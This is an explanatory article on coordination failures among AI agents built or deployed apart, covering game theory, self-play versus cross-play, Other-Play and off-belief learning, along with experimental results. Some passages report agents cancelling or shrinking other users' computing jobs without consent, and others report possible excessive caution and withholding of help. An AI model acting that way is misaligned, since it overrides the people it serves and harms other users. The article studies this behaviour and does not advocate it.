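# Coordination failures among independently deployed AI agents

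## Games, equilibria and agents that were built apart

A coordination failure among AI agents occurs when several agents each act sensibly for themselves or the people they serve, but end up with an outcome that all of them rank below another they could have reached and kept to together. Economists studied such failures among people and firms long before software could act on anyone's behalf. They are now a practical problem for AI because agents from different developers, or working for different users, share roads, codebases and budgets. Most of the basic ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

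Two cars approach each other on a dirt road. There is room to pass if each driver keeps to their own right, and equally if each keeps to their own left. No law or custom settles which side to take, the drivers cannot talk, and each has to steer before seeing what the other does. If they pick the same side they pass. If they pick different sides they meet bumper to bumper and both have to stop. Count passing as 1 for each driver and stopping as 0:

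| | Second driver keeps right | Second driver keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a payoff table. The drivers are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. Here that is just a choice of side, but in a longer game it would have to cover every situation that might come up. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is from each player's standpoint. The first driver's payoff is before the comma and the second driver's is after it.

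A best response is whichever strategy gives a player the highest payoff, taking the other players' choices as fixed. Against a driver who keeps right, the best response is to keep right, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Both drivers keeping right is one, since either of them would drop from 1 to 0 by switching. Both keeping left is another, for the same reason. The two remaining cells are not equilibria: either driver would gain by switching sides while the other stayed put. (If both switch at once they are stuck again, as people sometimes find in corridors.)

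The game has two equally good equilibria, and being rational does not help a driver choose between them. Suppose the first driver thinks there is a probability *p* that the second will keep right. Keeping right is then worth *p* on average and keeping left is worth 1 − *p*, so right is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. But the driver still needs a value for *p*. The second driver's choice depends on a guess about the first, which depends on a guess about the second, and so on without ever producing a number. Swapping "left" and "right" turns any argument for keeping right into an equally good one for keeping left. Something outside the payoff table has to break the tie, such as a law, a habit or a memory of the last time the two met.

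In a third equilibrium, at *p* = ½, both drivers choose a side by tossing a fair coin. Neither can gain by doing anything else, since both sides have an expected payoff of ½ against a driver who chooses this way, but the cars block each other half the time. Many games have several equilibria, and Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if random strategies like this are allowed.

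### Games in which the other player can be ignored

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. The road becomes a zero-sum game if the second driver is a pursuer who wants to block the first. The first driver now gets +1 for passing and −1 for being blocked, and the pursuer gets the opposite. If the first driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, then whichever side the pursuer takes, the driver gets past half the time and averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. If the pursuer tosses a coin, the driver also averages 0, whichever side the driver takes. Zero is the value of this game, meaning the average payoff that each side can secure without knowing anything about the other.

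Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, and an equilibrium strategy secures it against any opponent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers of competitive agents can therefore make them as capable as possible without considering who the other player will be. It also doesn't matter if the game has several equilibria. Suppose the first player follows one equilibrium and the second player follows another. The first gets at least the value and the second concedes no more than the value, so the result is exactly the value and neither could have gained by switching. By contrast, if the two drivers on the dirt road follow different equilibria, both cars end up at a standstill.

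A player could win more than the guaranteed amount from a weak opponent, and the guarantee does not carry over to games with three or more players. A driver in the original road game can also secure a payoff against anybody by tossing a coin, but only ½. To get the full 1, the driver has to commit to a side, and the payoff is then 1 or 0 depending on what the other car does. Designing a good driver for that road therefore requires some idea of who else will be on it.

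### Common interests and mixed motives

The dirt road is a common-interest game, meaning that all the players rank the outcomes in the same order. This requires more than wanting the same thing, since two agents may both want a prize that only one can win. Hammond and colleagues note that people rarely meet the condition in full (even teammates may care who scores), whereas a developer can quite easily give two AI agents exactly the same goal. They also consider two driverless cars on one road close enough to a common-interest case, because both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting slightly ahead.

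Usually interests agree in part and conflict in part, and the game is then a mixed-motive game. Take a street with parked cars along both sides and room for one vehicle between them. Two drivers meet in the middle. Each would most like to go first (3), would accept reversing to let the other through (2), would find it a waste if both reversed (1), and would like it least if both pressed on and got stuck (0):

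| | Second driver presses on | Second driver reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver presses on** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **First driver reverses** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the two equilibria where neither driver chooses at random, one car goes and the other makes way. Both drivers prefer either of these to getting stuck, but each prefers a different one.

Economists can compare outcomes without adding up different people's payoffs. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the standstill (0, 0) to (3, 2) is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (3, 2) to (2, 3) is not, because the first driver's payoff falls. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. On this street, it consists of the two outcomes in which one car makes way.

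The street also has an equilibrium in which each driver presses on with probability one half and gets 1.5 on average. A rule that always made the same driver reverse would give that driver 2, so even the driver it treats worse would be better off with the rule than without one. Coordination failures are either mismatches, such as the standstill, or inferior equilibria, in which the choices fit together but another equilibrium would have been better for everyone.

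### What an AI agent is

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems based on language models that can reason, plan and use tools to carry out tasks. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies instructions and a list of tools, which are commands for things like running code, editing a calendar, sending a message or paying for something. When the model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done or the program stops it. Practitioners call the accumulated text the agent's context and the surrounding program its scaffolding. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

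Other agents contain no language model. A trained control policy, for example, is a function from sensor readings to actions such as steering and braking, which a developer fits to recorded human driving or improves by trial and error in simulation. Hammond and colleagues reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concede that the line is not always clear. In game theory, the strategy of either kind of agent is its whole mapping from observations to actions. A language-model agent's strategy depends on the model, the instructions and the context together, so even its developer usually cannot write it down and give it to someone else.

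### Four senses of "independent"

Agents can be independent of one another in at least four ways. Each deprives them of something different, and we may learn little about the others from an experiment on one.

**Different developers.** When two companies design, train and test their agents separately, the agents have no shared training. They also lack several things that joint development tends to provide: a common message format, a joint trial before release, and an engineer with the authority to change both systems. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers currently build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon have to interact.

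One developer can train the same program twice from different random starting values and get agents that fail together. If the task is to pass an oncoming vehicle on a dirt road, one run might produce a policy that always keeps right and the other a policy that always keeps left. Each would score perfectly with its training partner, but the two would collide with each other because, despite having the same design and goal, they did not train together. Researchers look for this problem by comparing self-play, in which an agent is paired with itself or its training partners, with cross-play, in which it is paired with an agent produced separately.

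**Different principals.** Two agents may run on the same model and still pursue different goals because they act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this situation. Each user has their own goal, no common goal is built in, and all the users draw on a single resource. Their requests compete but leave room for useful compromises, so the payoff table is mixed-motive.

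**Separate contexts.** Copies of one model can work for one principal towards one goal and still lack shared information, because each copy works only from its own context. One may have read the message that settles which side of the road to use while the other has not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists context, scaffolding and the underlying model as the only things that distinguish one agent from another, so copies inside identical scaffolding differ only in context. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, each agent in a team begins with its own user's request and has to find out about the rest.

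Real cases combine these in various ways:

| Case | Developers | Training | Principals | Contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotaxis of rival companies on one street | different | separate | different | separate |
| Two customers' agents, same model, one food order | same | shared | different | separate |
| Two training runs of one laboratory's policy | same | separate | same | separate |
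| Two copies of a model working for one customer | same | shared | same | separate |

Each row involves a different obstacle. Agents trained separately may face the dirt-road table and expect different sides. When the principals differ, the table itself changes from one like the dirt road's to one like the narrow street's. Agents with separate contexts may not realise that they are in the same game.

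### Where such agents already meet

Agents that were built apart probably meet most often in software teams. In the blog post accompanying their paper, Paliskara and colleagues mention Slack Code, a feature of the workplace chat service Slack that puts agents from different companies, such as Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot, into channels where a whole team works. Researchers have begun to build tests around this kind of work. *CooperBench* has 600 programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects, and in each task two agents are given separate features to add to one codebase. Either agent could build its feature alone, but the two sets of changes may clash. Paliskara and colleagues simulate a later stage, in which four users each want a correction merged before a release deadline. The users' agents share one or two testing machines, too few to get every change through in time.

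Group purchases are a more everyday example. The delivery company DoorDash offers a command-line tool that lets several people's agents add to one cart. Paliskara and colleagues built a simulated version in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 users order food under a spending cap, so one person's request affects what the others can have.

Driverless cars from different companies meet without any prior arrangement. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox both run robotaxis in San Francisco (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, 2026). In Austin, Texas, they share the streets with Tesla, which opened its Cybercab service to the public there on 4 September 2026. The following month, a bystander filmed one car from each company blocking one another in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026),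 the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, and the cars couldn't communicate with those of another make. One video doesn't show how often this happens. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) suggests a reason to expect more such standoffs: the companies trained their cars to cope with the erratic behaviour of human drivers, and other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

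## What counts as a coordination failure

The standoff in Austin probably delayed all three robotaxis, and each would have got through sooner if one of them had made way at once. If so, it was a coordination failure. It would not have been one if any car had benefited from the jam, or if none had had room to reverse. Nor would it have been one if a car that had promised to wait did better by going anyway. The others could not have relied on that promise, because agents can keep to an outcome together only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

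### Mismatches and inferior equilibria

Suppose two agents each write half of a program that calculates distances. The halves exchange results, so the program works only if both agents use the same unit. As in the dirt road example, each agent gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. If one uses metres and the other feet, the result is a mismatch, meaning that their choices belong to different equilibria and do not fit together. Either agent could fix this alone by switching units, if it notices the problem and the other doesn't also switch. Mismatches therefore do the most damage when agents choose only once or notice too late to switch.

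Later the two agents consider replacing an old interface with a better one. The old interface is worth 1 to an agent whatever the other does. The new one is worth 2 to each if both adopt it and nothing to an agent that adopts it alone:

| | Second agent keeps old | Second agent adopts new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent keeps old** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **First agent adopts new** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

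If both keep the old interface, they are in an inferior equilibrium. Neither can get to the better one alone, because an agent that moves first drops from 1 to 0. Even if both can see exactly what is wrong, they may stay where they are. (Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.)

Economists usually use "coordination failure" to mean an inferior equilibrium, as in a slump where firms do not invest because other firms are not investing. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2007) likewise surveys laboratory experiments on games where one equilibrium is better for everybody. Tyran's encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* recommends "miscoordination" for players who fail to reach any equilibrium. AI researchers more often use "coordination failure" to mean a mismatch between agents' strategies. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) compares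 self-play with cross-play and treats a gap between the two scores as a sign that separately produced strategies are incompatible.

Mismatches and inferior equilibria are worth distinguishing because fixing one can cause the other. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both use the new interface, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. Both start on the old interface, and their manager offers a bonus of 0.2 for switching, which persuades each agent independently with probability ½. Each agent then gets an average of ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.75, plus 0.1 from the bonus. The total of 0.85 is less than the 1 it got before. *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022) proves a general version of this result for investment subsidies. A subsidy that ends an inferior equilibrium without getting everyone to invest lowers welfare if mismatches are harmful and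 the subsidy is not very large.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Now change two numbers in the original interface table. An agent that keeps the old interface while the other adopts the new one gets 3 instead of 1, perhaps because it benefits from the other's work without doing any:

| | Second agent keeps old | Second agent adopts new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent keeps old** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
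| **First agent adopts new** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. In game theory terms, an agent cooperates if it adopts the new interface, which would benefit both agents if both did it, and defects if it doesn't. An agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both agents therefore defect, which is the only equilibrium, and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player knows its own payoffs. In the original interface game, by contrast, an agent has to guess what the other will do.

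The games also differ in what an agreement achieves. Suppose both agents promise to adopt the new interface, and each believes the other. In the original game, an agent does best by keeping its promise, which yields 2, while breaking it yields 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the promise yields 2 but breaking it yields 3. Mutual defection is therefore not a coordination failure in the sense used here, even though both agents rank it below mutual cooperation. Usage varies, though. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) has "coordination failures" in its subtitle, although its formal model is a game in which universal defection is the only equilibrium.

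Institutions can change which game two agents are playing. If the agents' principals sign an enforceable contract with a penalty of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, the payoff for doing so falls from 3 to 1, and the payoffs are again those in the original interface table. Both agents might still keep the old interface out of caution, but neither would have an incentive to break an agreement.

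Repetition can do something similar without a court. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a probability of 0.6 of leading to another. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting ever after. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. With the payoffs above (Skyrms's are one higher throughout), two trigger players expect 2 × 2.5 = 5 each and two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. When a defector meets a trigger player, the defector gets 3 in the first round and the trigger player gets 0. Both then get 1 per round for an expected 1.5 further rounds:

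| | Second agent plays trigger | Second agent always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent plays trigger** | 5, 5 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **First agent always defects** | 4.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

There are now two equilibria. Against a trigger player, the trigger strategy pays 5 and constant defection pays only 4.5, so two agents that trust each other have no reason to defect. If each defects because it expects the other to, they are in the worse equilibrium. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if the game is likely enough to continue. If the probability of continuing is *d*, the trigger strategy pays more than constant defection against a trigger player when 2/(1 − *d*) exceeds 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above one half.

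With more strategies to choose from, there are many more equilibria. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* gives an example in which one player cooperates only two thirds of the time and the other always cooperates, with permanent defection as the penalty for deviating. If the first agent defects in every third round, it averages 2⅓ per round and the second agent averages 1⅓. The second agent accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1 per round, and a continuation probability of 0.9 is high enough for the arrangement to hold. The reverse arrangement, in which the second agent has the privilege of defecting, is also an equilibrium. The result is a mismatch if each agent believes that the privilege is its own. Both defect in the third round, each treats the other's defection as a breach, and both get 1 per round from then on.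 Repetition has turned part of the problem of temptation into a problem of settling on the same arrangement, although constant defection is still an equilibrium. Agents that expect to meet only once still face the whole problem of temptation.

### Shared goals and different principals

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. They define collusion as cooperation we do not want, such as between competing sellers. When we do want cooperation, they call the failure miscoordination if the agents' objectives are identical and conflict if the objectives only partly overlap. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the Pareto frontier, including wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake, and two cars stuck in a narrow street.

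Hammond and colleagues formally define miscoordination only for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, who miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of the best outcome. They add that miscoordination can also occur among agents that have many interests in common but don't agree on everything.

The narrow definition makes failures easier to measure, because agents with identical preferences agree on which outcome is best, but it is too strict for agents with different principals. Suppose that in the metres-and-feet game, the first agent's user slightly prefers metres, so that both agents using metres is worth 1.01 to that user instead of 1, and the second agent's user slightly prefers feet. The users' preferences are no longer identical, so the same broken program now counts as conflict instead of miscoordination under the narrow definition. But the agents produced it in the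 same way, and agreeing on a unit in advance would still have prevented it.

A drawback of the wider definition is that it includes failures that better predictions might not have prevented. As users' preferences move further apart, an agent may deliberately hold out for its favourite outcome. A driver who presses on in a narrow street may know that the other driver wants to pass, and may be betting that the other will give way first. If they get stuck, it still counts as a coordination failure. Even so, the wider definition seems to fit separately deployed agents better, because it distinguishes the stuck cars, which had a better equilibrium available, from agents in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, which did not. Hammond and colleagues' term "conflict" covers both.

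### Some hard cases

**Two agents want the same prize.** Suppose two assistants try to book the last appointment of the day, which is worth 10 to either user. If one gets it and the other gets nothing, this is not a coordination failure, because no other outcome would have been better for both users. But if the clinic cancels both requests and charges each user 1, both end up with −1. This is a coordination failure, because both users would have been better off if either assistant had stood aside. A coin toss beforehand would have prevented it. Similarly, a conflict between agents with incompatible tasks is a coordination failure only if it leaves both worse off than some settlement they could have kept to.

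Whether an outcome counts as a coordination failure depends on which parties we include. If two sellers meet repeatedly, high prices can be an equilibrium that both prefer to low ones. Competition between them is then a coordination failure among the sellers, and Kets and colleagues model it that way. But customers benefit from low prices, so once we include them, the outcome is no longer worse for everyone. A coordination failure among agents may therefore be good for the public, which is why Hammond and colleagues begin by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate at all.

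**One agent is too weak to do its part.** If an agent cannot write working code in any unit, and the stronger agent could not have taken over the work, the pair had no better outcome within reach and the failure is one of competence. Competence and coordination failures can produce similar team scores. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested whether models would help one another when they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 used bargaining terms such as "leverage" 373 times, although the environment contained no market. GPT-4.1-mini showed explicit signs of withholding in only 0.3% of cases but still got poor results because it was not good enough at the task.

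Paliskara and colleagues tried to avoid this confusion by choosing tasks within each agent's abilities, but some of it remained. In one experiment, patients' agents booked appointments at a simulated clinic. When agents running on GPT-5.6-terra had no message channel, some stopped replying altogether in 118 of 120 runs, and the software retired them.

**A fall in the group's total is not a coordination failure if one member gains.** In the prisoner's dilemma above, moving from mutual cooperation to lone defection reduces the total from 4 to 3. The loser has a complaint, but the defector does not rank the new outcome below the old one. A total can also rise while some members lose. Paliskara and colleagues had researchers' agents share a budget for computing jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run,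 and runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. To show strictly that a team failed to coordinate, we would need to compare outcomes user by user.

### What to compare a team with

Most experiments report only a group score, and its meaning depends on what it is compared with. One option is to compare it with the best joint outcome. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues calculated this outcome exactly by going through the sets of jobs that fitted the limits and picking the most valuable. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30% of it. The missing 70% includes every kind of mistake, including those a single agent might also make, such as misjudging which jobs mattered.

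The coordinator baseline gives all the users to one agent running on the same model. It reached 64% here, so 34 of the 70 missing percentage points were lost only when each user had a separate agent. But a coordinator also reads every request in one context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that in such comparisons, when one system has a longer context or makes more tool calls, a better score may reflect extra information instead of better coordination.

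The clinic experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. In half of the scenarios each patient gave all the facts about their urgency in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. The measure was how often the clinic booked an urgent patient in time and also rebooked the patient who lost a slot. The coordinator's lead over a team with a message channel, in percentage points, was:

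| Model | All facts in one call | Facts scattered over several calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |

For the two GPT models and Sonnet 5, most of the coordinator's lead over the team in the scattered scenarios seems to come from agents not having the facts together. For Opus 5 and Qwen, the lead barely depends on how agents receive the facts. Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. With firmer booking instructions, the Opus 5 team succeeded 95.3% of the time across all the scenarios, against 84.3% for the ordinary coordinator. The coordinator's success rate is therefore not an upper limit for the team, and part of the apparent coordination problem may have been excessive caution by individual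 agents.

A third benchmark is the result each agent gets when no other users are competing for the resource. This measures whether the agent can do the job at all, but it is not a fair target for a team if the resource can't meet everyone's needs. In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers wanted work requiring 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process) from a budget of 100 million, so no amount of coordination could have given each of them what they would have got alone.

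### Whether capability will solve the problem

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at general skills such as communicating and reasoning about others, though they think it may still pose risks in the near term. Part of their reasoning is that if agents have identical preferences and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, where greater capability may make outcomes worse because the agents' own objectives are opposed to the outcome we want.

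This argument is weaker for agents with different principals. The agent that makes the announcement can pick the equilibrium its own user likes best, and the others may refuse to follow. So even if Hammond and colleagues are right about agents with identical goals, their prediction may not extend to coordination failures in the wider sense.

The early evidence is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Their scores in coordination games were close together, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the mean, but cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 8% to 57% among Google's models alone. This fits the idea that conflict depends on something other than ability, though simple coordination games may be too easy to reveal differences between current models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent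 Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) used a harder environment and scored basic progress separately from coordination. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned only 17.5% of the available coordination reward at the hardest level, and some models weaker at the basic task did relatively better at coordinating.

Hayler and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably coordinate better in a simple signalling game. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option, as the game called for, but it was associated with worse coordination in Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. Because the agents could not talk before playing, the experiment tests how well they reason about a partner, but not how much they would gain from better communication.

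## Agents that follow different conventions

Two agents that cannot communicate before they act have to rely on what each has already learned. That usually includes conventions, such as keeping right, which work only if both agents follow them.

### How self-play produces private conventions

Researchers first studied this problem with agents that learn by reinforcement. Such an agent tries moves, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to a high score. In self-play, it practises with copies of itself and learns from the score they achieve together.

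A common test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the players lay down cards of five colours in ascending order and score up to 25 points as a team. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, which they learn about from hints. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. The team starts with only eight hint tokens, so it does better if a hint conveys more than its literal meaning.

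Suppose early in training, one player happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when the partner's leftmost card is safe to play. A partner who responds by playing that card scores a little more often, so training strengthens the response. This makes the hint more useful, so training strengthens the hint too. Eventually "blue" means "play your leftmost card", whatever colour that card is. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this as an example of the tricks self-play agents learn. A second training run might just as easily use "red" to mean the same thing.

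An agent's self-play score is its average score when paired with a copy of itself. The cross-play score of two agents is their average score when paired with each other, averaged over both seat orders. Self-play training raises the self-play score and improves the cross-play score only by chance. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, measured both scores for Hanabi agents from four runs of a standard self-play method. The agents averaged 24.5 points with copies of themselves and 15.6 with agents from the other runs.

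Zero-shot coordination is an agent's ability to work well with a separately trained partner the first time they meet. In the usual version of the problem, developers may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on anything specific to the game, because that would let them simply agree on a convention. They need a method that produces agents that coordinate well even when each developer runs it separately.

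### The lever game and Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1.0 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, and gets that payoff with its training partner. Which one it learns to pull is a matter of chance, so two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, for an average payoff of about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, as people might do because it stands out. But self-play agents learn to avoid the odd lever, since a pair that trains together can always get 1.0 from one of the other nine.

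Other-Play changes what the training rewards. A symmetry of a game is a way of relabelling it that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. In each training game, Other-Play applies a random symmetry φ to the partner's policy, and it looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that does best on average:

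maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Suppose an agent pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and one of the others the rest of the time. Relabelling never affects the odd lever but spreads the partner's other pulls evenly over the other nine, so the average payoff is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9. The average is highest at *q* = 1, where it is 0.9, compared with 0.11 at *q* = 0. Every run therefore learns to pull the odd lever, so agents from separate runs choose the same lever.

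In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Other-Play shuffles the partner's colours during training, so a code in which "blue" means "play your leftmost card" fails, and agents learn codes that treat all colours alike. This raised the average cross-play score of Hu and colleagues' agents from about 2.5 points to about 15, while their self-play score stayed near 24. When paired with humans, the Other-Play agents also did better than self-play agents.

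Other-Play requires somebody to specify the symmetries in advance, which is hard in a game more complicated than levers or cards. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible policies can all maximise the Other-Play objective. For example, two players might choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds, seeing each other's first choice before making the second. If they matched in the first round, they can be sure of matching again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Neither rule mentions a particular lever, so relabelling the levers doesn't affect either rule. One training run may learn to repeat and another to switch, and agents from the two runs will then fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first.

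Treutlein and colleagues added a rule for breaking such ties and proved that the revised method is optimal for their formal version of the problem. But a tie-breaking rule is an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary conventions. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture the original aim.

### Off-belief learning and the Cat and Dog game

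Another approach is to stop agents from reading hidden meanings into each other's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, illustrated theirs with a small game called Cat and Dog. A player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Bob is behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice has four options:

- end the game, for 1 point
- remove the wall, at a cost of 5 points
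- turn on a light on Bob's side of the wall, for free
- leave the light off, for free

If Alice has not ended the game, Bob either guesses the animal or ends the game for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice and Bob share all gains and losses.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and they are certain to score −5 + 10 = 5 points. Using the light instead could score the full 10, but only if they agree on what it means, and "on means cat" works exactly as well as "on means dog". If *p* is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intended, signalling and guessing scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. When neither player has any reason to expect one code over the other, *p* is one half and the average is 0, less than they would score by ending the game at once.

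Once Alice has used the light, the safe 5 points are no longer available, so guessing only has to beat half a point, which it does whenever *p* is above 0.525. Bob is therefore right to guess if he is moderately confident, even if Alice should not have signaled.

Two players trained by self-play settle on a code and can get 10 points every time. In off-belief learning, each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which at first is random. A light switched at random carries no information, so Bob still considers both animals equally likely and takes the half point. Alice does better by removing the wall. In Hanabi, the same assumption limits a hint to its literal content, such as which cards are blue. The resulting policy can become the reference for another round of training, so conventions form in stages, building on what the hints literally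 reveal. Separate runs tend to go through the same stages because they start from the same reference policy.

In tests by Chirra and colleagues, one set of Hanabi agents trained this way averaged 24.3 points both in self-play and with agents from other training runs. The same agents averaged only 5.6 points with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, although two copies of the bot average 21 points together. Agents that coordinate well with others trained by the same method may still do very poorly with other partners.

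### Two rules of the road

Agents can also learn conflicting conventions in training. Hammond and colleagues simulated two cars on a two-lane road with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which require drivers to move to the right, and another on Indian rules, which the researchers described as requiring a move to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training questions and answers, and people checked them. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene in words, and the two fine-tuned models then chose moves such as changing lanes or keeping their speed.

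The drivers blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training. Hammond and colleagues caution that the experiment left out the complex sensors and continuous controls of a real car. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, released by OpenAI in 2022, and a current model might notice that the other car was following different rules and adjust. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on weak models. Each driver did what it was trained to do, and a more capable driver might do so more reliably.

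### What language models do when they have no convention

A language model that reads the rules of Cat and Dog for the first time has not practised a code with a partner, so it might recognise that no code exists and remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues tested this in Cat and Dog, and also ran eight other small games, using two kinds of agent. Text agents chose each move after reading a description of the game. Code agents had one attempt to write a program that would play it. The researchers told both kinds that they would meet independently produced partners and asked them to play accordingly.

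Pairs of different models scored well below 5 in Cat and Dog. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, saw no inherent reason to prefer either code but reasoned that turning the light on would usually mean the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light as a natural warning and guessed dog. Gemini 3 Pro scored well when paired with itself because it used the same code every time.

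Other models were less consistent. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information about which it was. Yet as Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed cat if the light was on and dog if it was off. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall as Alice and took the half point as Bob.

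Perhaps the models were relying on a similar partner to choose the same code. To check, Hayler and colleagues told each model that it was playing with an identical copy of itself. Their results got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals.

Cat and Dog is the signalling game in which, as mentioned earlier, extra reasoning helped some models but not others. The percentages below show how often newer models chose to remove the wall:

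| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Hayler and colleagues found that smaller models that reasoned for longer were more likely to imagine a shared convention that did not exist. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. The evidence for Grok 4.1 Fast is weaker. It scored 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 at low, medium and high effort, but the standard errors are about 1, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

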